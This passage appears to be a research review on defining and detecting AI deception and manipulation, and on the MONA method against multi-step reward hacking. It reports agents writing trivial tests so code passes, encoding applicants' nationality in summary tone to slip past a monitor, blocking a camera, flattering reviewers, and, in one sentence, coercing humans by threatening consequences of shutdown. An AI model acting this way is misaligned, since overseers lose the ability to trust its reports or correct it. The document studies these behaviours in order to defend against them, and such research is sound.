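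Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They could have found the best policies in both games by hand. Each game has one step, and the check covers every setting, 2 in the war game and 6 in the second. If a report depended on 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be over a million settings to check. For larger problems, they suggest checking a random sample of settings, but a sample can miss a policy that deceives only rarely.

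Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and a policy that deceives nobody can still be a poor choice. One example is always retreating in the war game, when the target attacks those who retreat. Relative to always retreating, the signaller does not intend to prevent an attack, so the check would approve the deceptive policy.

The experiments also hold the target's policy fixed. Sahbane and colleagues justify this by choosing games in which deception rarely benefits the signaller, so the target should keep trusting the signal. If only 40% of signallers were strong, a target facing signallers that always defend would attack them all. At that proportion, the war game instead has an equilibrium in which weak signallers defend two thirds of the time and the target attacks half of those who defend. The signaller's average payoff is 1.4 and the target's is 0.6. If the signaller had to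 be honest and the target knew this, their average payoffs would be 1.8 and 1.0. Both players would gain from a shield that the target could trust, but a model with a fixed target cannot show this.

### Reading intention from what a system does

The check in these games relies on the designers knowing the signaller's utility, but they may not know what a trained system is pursuing. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have had the same effect, the system behaviourally intends the outcome. They prove that this definition matches the original if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility.

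They apply the test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which a coin lies at the right-hand end of each level. Other researchers had placed the coin directly in front of a trained agent, which ignored it and kept running to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course, so they had intended to get it.

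Ward and colleagues also try the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 replies that they should call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, which suggests that it gave its earlier answer to get the user medical help. In another case, GPT-4 has instructions to get the user to say "banana". It stops hinting once the user says it, but keeps hinting if the user says "apple".

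A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both cases, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to hold fixed.

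An overseer could use the same design to look for deception by telling a model that a reviewer has already approved its work and seeing whether its report becomes more candid. As in the C-4 case, the result would need careful interpretation, because this message might also remind the model that somebody is reviewing its work.

Beliefs are no easier to establish. Much like the causal-game definition, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. It notes that this is hard to apply to language models, because a model that says something false may be playing a role, or the conversation may have changed what it believes.

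### Defining deception by its effects

These difficulties have led some researchers to leave intention out. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, survey the field and adopt a definition from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, allowing for the receiver's limits.
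- The receiver's belief does not match the signaller's belief, although it need not be false.

The weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions if it believes it is weak. Applying the definition no longer requires attributing an intention to the signaller, but it still requires knowing what the signaller believes.

The last condition leads to different verdicts when the signaller is wrong. Suppose a faulty instrument makes an agent think that sound work is flawed, and it reports "fine" to keep the task going. The causal-game definition does not count this as deception, because the reviewer's belief is true. The effect-based definition does, because the reviewer's belief does not match the agent's. The effect-based verdict is more informative for an overseer who wants to predict how the agent will behave next time, because the agent would have sent the same report if the work had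 really been flawed. The survey's summaries are not consistent on this point, since they describe deception as causing false beliefs.

The two definitions also differ when the signaller benefits by accident. In the version of the war game where weak signallers prefer to defend, drawn with a single utility node, the target mistakes a weak signaller for a strong one and the signaller gains. This meets the effect-based conditions, even though the signaller does not intend to prevent an attack.

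Leaving out intention entirely would make the definition too broad. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises this problem for manipulation, giving the example of a system that does something covert and harmful while trying actions at random. Chen and colleagues address it by separating strategic signals from errors that happen to be useful. They count a false statement as strategic if the system makes it more often when it is more useful, if it recurs reliably in similar situations, and if it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

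Requiring a signal to track its usefulness is close to testing for intention. In the original war game, a weak signaller defends if avoiding an attack is worth 2, but retreats if it is worth 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets for its preferred action. In the version where weak signallers prefer to defend, they do so whatever avoiding an attack is worth. The signal is therefore strategic in the original game and accidental in the other version, which agrees with the test of intention when there is one utility node. The effect-based definition leaves out intention, but researchers use something like it when they decide which cases to count.

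Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a related criticism with a system that flips two fair coins. One coin decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Judging only by outcomes, we would call this deceit, even though the second coin is independent of the first and of any advantage.

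Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report. A system that has traded can gain by denying it, while a system that has not traded gains nothing by claiming that it did. If a system favours falsehood only when it benefits, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading the user affects its choice. A system that favours both kinds equally may simply be inaccurate. For language models, Shkolnikov uses the scores a model assigns to possible answers, because random sampling can produce a false answer from a model that strongly favours the true one. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, deceptive-looking behaviour sometimes appeared without the mechanism that seemed to explain it, but other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

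Shkolnikov also argues that a model prompted to play a dishonest trader has not developed the goal of deceiving by itself. The causal-game definition does not depend on where the goal came from, so the signaller in the war game deceives even though the game's designers chose its payoffs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) looks at the designers instead, and assesses intent by whether an algorithm has its structure in order to cause a particular outcome. An overseer deciding whether to trust a report needs to know whether the system misleads people when doing so serves its goal, whatever the source of that goal. The source matters when somebody has to decide who is responsible or how to fix the system.

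### True statements and silence

A signaller can mislead without saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the social game *Among Us*, likewise counts both hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a wrong belief as deception.

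The causal-game definition covers these cases because it does not depend on whether the signal is true. Defending, for example, is an action rather than a statement. Silence can also count as a signal if the analyst includes it among the signaller's options. Suppose an agent can send a list of flaws or send nothing, the reviewer continues the task unless they receive a list, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever the task continues. An agent that never sends a list deceives the reviewer about flawed work, because it would do equally well by sending one if the task were going to continue anyway, the reviewer acts as if the work were sound, and the agent's behaviour does not indicate that it believes this.

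The analyst still has to choose which proposition to test for belief. The traveller may correctly believe that planes have crashed recently and that this flight is very probably safe, and stay at home out of fear. They would also have stayed at home if they had learned that this flight would crash, and would have boarded if they had learned that it would not, so by the behavioural definition they believe that it will crash. This counts as deception under the definition, although the speaker may have changed only how frightened the traveller is.

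### Influence without a false belief

It may be more accurate to say that the speaker manipulated the traveller. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation need not involve a false belief. It describes notions of manipulation along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it acts with intent, how unaware the person is of the influence, and whether the influence is harmful.

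Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in that its target is unaware of the influence. People who know that somebody is trying to influence them are being persuaded if they accept the influence and coerced if they do not. For example, an agent that coerces a human by threatening bad consequences if it is shut down may say nothing false, and the human may fully understand the situation.

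Manipulation without deception can get past a shield of the kind that Sahbane and colleagues tested. The agent described earlier reports every flaw it finds, but removes a reviewer's caution by flattering them about sound work. The reviewer correctly believes that this work is sound, so the deception check finds no false belief and approves the policy. The reviewer's caution was useful only for catching flaws that the agent had missed, and flattery removes it in those cases. The agent's mistakes about those flaws are honest, so they don't count as deception either.

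Checking for manipulation directly is harder than checking for deception. Asking people whether a system influenced them without their knowledge may prompt them to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the system works. Researchers also disagree about which changes in a person are harmful. Some have proposed a stricter rule that counts all intentional influence on people as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* objects that this rule would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, even though such a system would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe.

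## Agents and overseers that interact over many steps

The signalling games lasted one round, so the signaller could not benefit from the target's future trust. An agent that works with the same overseer for a long time can change what that person later checks, believes and approves, and it may start doing so well before it gains anything.

Suppose a reviewer oversees two tasks in turn, and both are flawed. The agent earns 1 if the first task continues and 5 if the second does. The reviewer follows the agent's first report. If the agent admits the first flaw, the reviewer concludes that the agent is honest and follows its second report too. If the agent says the first task is fine, the reviewer inspects the second task and stops it. An agent that hides both flaws earns 1, and one that admits both earns 0. The best policy is to admit the first flaw and hide the second, which earns 5.

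If *T* is the reviewer's trust, the diagram contains the path

$$D_1 \to T \to H_2 \to U_2,$$

so the graph admits a control incentive on trust. To find out what the agent would do about it, an analyst using the single-decision theory first has to fix the agent's second report. If that report will be honest, the second task stops whatever the reviewer thinks of the agent, and the best first report is "fine". If the second report will be "fine", trust is worth 5 and the best first report is "problem". The right account of the first report therefore depends on a policy that the analysis takes as given. The reviewer can't solve the problem by judging each report separately, because the first one is true.

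### Training one step at a time

One remedy is to train the agent so that no step earns credit for what happens later. In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to do this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They aim to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might admit one flaw to hide another.

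Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses, in each state *s*, the action

$$\arg\max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,v(s') \,\big],$$

where *s′* is the next state and *v*(*s′*) is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The second term carries reward back from later steps to earlier ones. MONA replaces it with an overseer's opinion:

$$\arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big].$$

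Here $r^I$ is the reward for the step itself, and the approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. The researchers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary training algorithm on these.

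Their paper includes influence diagrams of both kinds of training. If $s_i$ now stands for the state that action $a_i$ produces, ordinary training has the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

for every later step *j*. The graph therefore admits a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only paths from the action to its own score are

$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i \quad\text{and}\quad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i.$$

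The action still affects later states, and later rewards still exist. But those rewards are no longer utility nodes for this decision and have no path to one, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on them. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't need an estimate of how the overseer's state would have developed under a default action, but someone has to forecast the value of every step.

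### The incentive to win approval now

The published MONA diagram has no node for the overseer. If one adds $B_i$, the overseer's belief about the action when rating it, the path $a_i \to B_i \to r^A_i$ appears, and the graph admits a control incentive on that belief. The MONA paper acknowledges that an agent can still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

For example, suppose one plan will produce results worth 5, and the overseer correctly forecasts 5. A second plan will produce results worth only 1, but its polished explanation leads the overseer to forecast 6. An agent trained with MONA chooses the second plan, whereas an agent trained on the actual results would choose the first, if somebody could measure them accurately. Like decoupled approval, MONA depends on people judging actions before seeing their consequences. The researchers suggest letting the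 agent explain its action before the overseer rates it, and accept that this makes hacking within a single step more likely.

The method also does not rule out every harmful sequence. In the two-task example, suppose the overseer's approval for admitting the first flaw is worth 2. The agent admits it, because hiding it is worth only 1, and the reviewer now trusts the agent. At the second step, hiding the flaw is worth 5, so the agent hides it unless the overseer's approval favours honesty by more than that. The reviewer is deceived as before, although the agent had no incentive to build trust for later use. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can stumble on the first half of a hack if that half is rewarded immediately. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such sequences, because long strategies that look good but are secretly bad should be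 hard to find by accident.

### Three test environments

To isolate the effect of short-sightedness, *MONA* compares agents that receive the same rewards at each step and differ only in whether each action is also trained on rewards from later steps. Two of the environments have two steps and use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rates the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality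 tests. The setup is artificial in that the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it.

The second environment concerns loan applications. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone, earning 1 for a correct decision and losing 1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicates the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. The best possible average reward without using nationality is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

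MONA agents scored about that much, while ordinary agents scored more and almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinary agents had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants, and then to reject the applications with negative summaries. To confirm this, the researchers made a causal intervention, changing only the nationality in each application and keeping the correct decision the same. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' did not.

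The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An intended solution that took 5 steps would earn 0.95, while a hack that took 15 steps would earn 1.85.

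Here the researchers calculated the overseer's approval. They found the best policy for a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first, and used that policy's expected future reward as the overseer's forecast. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With one step, it pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Adding noise to the forecasts made agents with short horizons fail the task more often, but even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizon. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

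The experiment supports the claim that short-sighted training removes the pressure to tamper with the camera. However, the overseer in the experiment was very good, since its forecasts came from the correct solution. The experiment doesn't show whether real people can forecast well enough to make such an agent useful.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, begins to examine it by replacing the calculated forecasts with learned ones. One model predicts how likely an action is to be part of intended behaviour, another predicts how likely it is to be part of a hack, and the approval is the difference between the two predictions. The first two rows of the table are Heath's reanalysis of data that the MONA team released, so they are not an independent replication. The third row is Heath's best new run with a learned overseer.

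| Training | Training steps | Hacking rate | Intended-behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, calculated approval | About 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails the task has had little chance to learn the hack, which takes more steps than the task itself. Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training and presents the runs as a pilot.

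### The cost of ignoring outcomes

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained on the whole episode. It does not learn strategies that the overseer fails to understand, whether harmful or excellent. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so a human rating each move would have discouraged it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, for which they expected better monitoring to be enough.

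The size of the loss depends on the overseer's forecasts. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn, the MONA agent is optimal. If it equals the future reward some expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best action at each step, assuming the expert would take over afterwards. These results assume perfect optimization and measure performance by the same reward, which may be faulty.

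An overseer who finds forecasting difficult may be tempted to look at results. In one experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained soon learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants again, because the frozen model responded to them. In the diagram, this adds the path

$$a_i \to \text{summary} \to \text{frozen model's decision} \to r^A_i,$$

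and with it a control incentive on the frozen model's decision.

The same thing can happen with a person in place of the frozen model. If an overseer completes the task themselves after each of the agent's actions and bases approval on how well it went, the agent gains by nudging the overseer into unknowingly finishing a hack. Asking outside forecasters has a related problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the summary. The safest form of approval depends only on whether the overseer can see why the action would help, but it is also the most restrictive.

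Designers can compromise by letting reward flow back over a few steps. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for reward hacking, but not always. The researchers give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better after two steps is worse in the end.

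### An adviser that invests in influence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, analyses an agent that does look ahead and whose only power is to give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. An adviser starts with ε = 0 and sends one message per round. A plain answer earns an approval of 1 and leaves ε unchanged. A message that cultivates reliance, for example by flattery, is slightly less useful and earns 0.9, but it closes a tenth of the gap between ε and 1:

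$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + 0.1\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

In both cases the person adds ε to their approval, because someone who relies on the adviser questions it less.

Cultivating once costs 0.1 now and raises approval by 0.1(1 − ε) in every later round. If the adviser multiplies each successive round's reward by a discount factor γ, the later gains are worth 0.1(1 − ε)γ/(1 − γ) in total. They exceed the cost as long as

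$$\varepsilon < 2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The optimal adviser therefore cultivates at the start, stops once ε passes this level, and gives plain answers from then on.

| Discount factor γ | Later gain from the first cultivating message | Level at which cultivation stops paying | Rounds of cultivation | Influence reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.08 | None: it never pays | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.34 |
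| 0.9 | 0.90 | 8/9 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 9.90 | About 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

Each round the person chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. In the example, both kinds of message steer them towards the easy one, so their average falls to 1 − ε, or about 0.11 when γ is 0.9. The adviser earns nothing extra for doing so. A message that recommended the person's own choice would earn as much approval as a plain answer. The adviser benefits from influence through the approval it brings, and the person's loss depends on which task the adviser then recommends. If it always recommends the hard task, the person still averages 1, but they can guarantee only 1 − ε if the advice changes.

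Oberman states the model as a Markov decision process and does not draw an influence diagram. Drawn as one, it contains the path from a message *m* through reliance to later approval,

$$m_t \to \varepsilon_{t+1} \to r_{t+1},$$

and the graph is the same for every discount factor above 0. The formal control incentive is also present at γ = 0.45, where the adviser never cultivates, because the reliance that one cultivating message builds would add 0.08 to its later reward. The adviser declines because getting that reliance costs 0.1. A control incentive on an overseer's trust can therefore exist without the optimal agent doing anything to increase that trust.

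### Why a check at deployment is not enough

A developer might test the adviser before release, find that people ignore its advice, and certify that it has no influence. In this model the finding would be correct, but the test measures ε only at the start, and the adviser's later messages change ε. With γ = 0.9, the adviser would reach an influence of 0.89 after 21 rounds.

Checking every message does not help either. No single message can shift the person's behaviour by more than the current ε, so a rule that sets this as the limit is always satisfied. A stricter limit can still miss the problem, because a message may build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Oberman proves that for any starting influence below 1, and any limit on the loss below the maximum, a patient enough adviser will eventually cause a loss above that limit.

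The adviser's optimal behaviour also depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose the adviser's cultivating messages close only a hundredth of the gap, γ is 0.95, and the person's reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round adds 0.097 in discounted later reward, which is less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending it. In a session of 16 rounds, it adds 0.102. The optimal adviser therefore never cultivates in the shorter session but does in the longer one. If a developer tests an adviser in short conversations and then gives it a long memory, the optimal behaviour in the tests can differ from the optimal behaviour in use.

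Resetting the person's reliance often enough removes the incentive, if a reset is possible. Deleting the adviser's memory may not erase the person's habits. A cap on influence limits the person's future losses but does not undo past steering. In another of Oberman's examples, advice can move the person into a bad situation they cannot leave. With influence capped at 0.05, an adviser that always pushes toward that situation has a 5% chance of succeeding each round, so the person has only an 8% chance of avoiding it for 50 rounds.

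The model is deliberately simple, and some of its assumptions favour the adviser. The person's reliance does not fall when the advice is bad, and they never work out what the adviser is doing. They also cannot use the advice as evidence for a plan of their own, as a driver might when a suggested detour implies traffic ahead. In an influence diagram, the person is a structure node with a fixed rule. If the person learned from bad advice, the adviser would gain less from cultivation. Reliance that fades by itself also limits influence, but may not end cultivation. In one case Oberman computed, with γ = 0.9 and reliance that fades by 5% a round, the adviser's influence settles at 2/3 and the adviser cultivates forever to keep it there.

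### Whether trained models behave like optimal agents

Oberman's adviser calculates the value of future reliance exactly. A trained language model may not pursue even a simple goal with all the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

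$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's return on the task, $\pi_0$ chooses at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over policies with the same abilities as the model. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and the model builds one of 17 cm but could build one of 18 cm by using its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

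The researchers estimated those abilities by testing each part of a task separately and simulating the result of combining the parts. The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, whose heights the model could measure only with random error. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In others, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors and irrelevant text interrupted it.

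Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but performance still fell well short of ability. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

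If a model does not take a second measurement that would plainly help, it may also not spend 21 rounds cultivating an overseer. But these results date from March and April 2025, so they do not show how 2026 models behave. They also exclude reasoning models, because those models often invented the environment's responses. A later study of a single language-model agent, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that the agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left a task equally difficult and to tasks with instrumental goals. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it. The effect of these cues matters for predictions from incentives, because a model they distract may depart from the optimal policy in ways that its objective does not explain.

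The goal in a prompt is also different from the objective in training. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given models other goals, such as keeping answers short. An influence diagram of training has the training reward as its utility node. A model may therefore fall short of its prompted goal because it follows habits that training rewarded.

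The MONA experiments provide more direct evidence, because the researchers knew the training reward and watched behaviour change. In all three environments, ordinary training moved the agent towards the behaviour that the incentive analysis predicts. In the programming environment, the ordinarily trained agent was already writing narrower tests than the MONA agent after 300 to 400 steps, before hacking was clearly visible in the training curves. The analysis did not predict how many steps the change would take or which trick the agent would find.

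In a fourth environment, which the researchers left out of their main results, agents had an incentive to coordinate but did not learn to do so reliably. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more than the other in half of them. Both could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some even encoded their price limits in their opening bids, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The researchers think this was most likely because learning was difficult with two agents and long episodes, so a different training setup might have produced the coordination.

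A model's starting habits also affect how it responds to incentives. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model still left nationality out and, as before, hid the information in the summary's tone. The researchers suggest that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, which limited what it tried during training. An analyst who knew only the reward would have predicted open references to nationality.

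For the same reason, removing an incentive does not remove a habit that a model already has. In a Camera Dropbox test that started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training eliminated the behaviour in about as many steps as it takes to teach the task from scratch. But the approval in that test came from a policy that never blocks the camera, so it favoured other actions at every step. If a model already flatters its overseer, and the overseer rates flattering answers highly, the same training would reinforce the habit.
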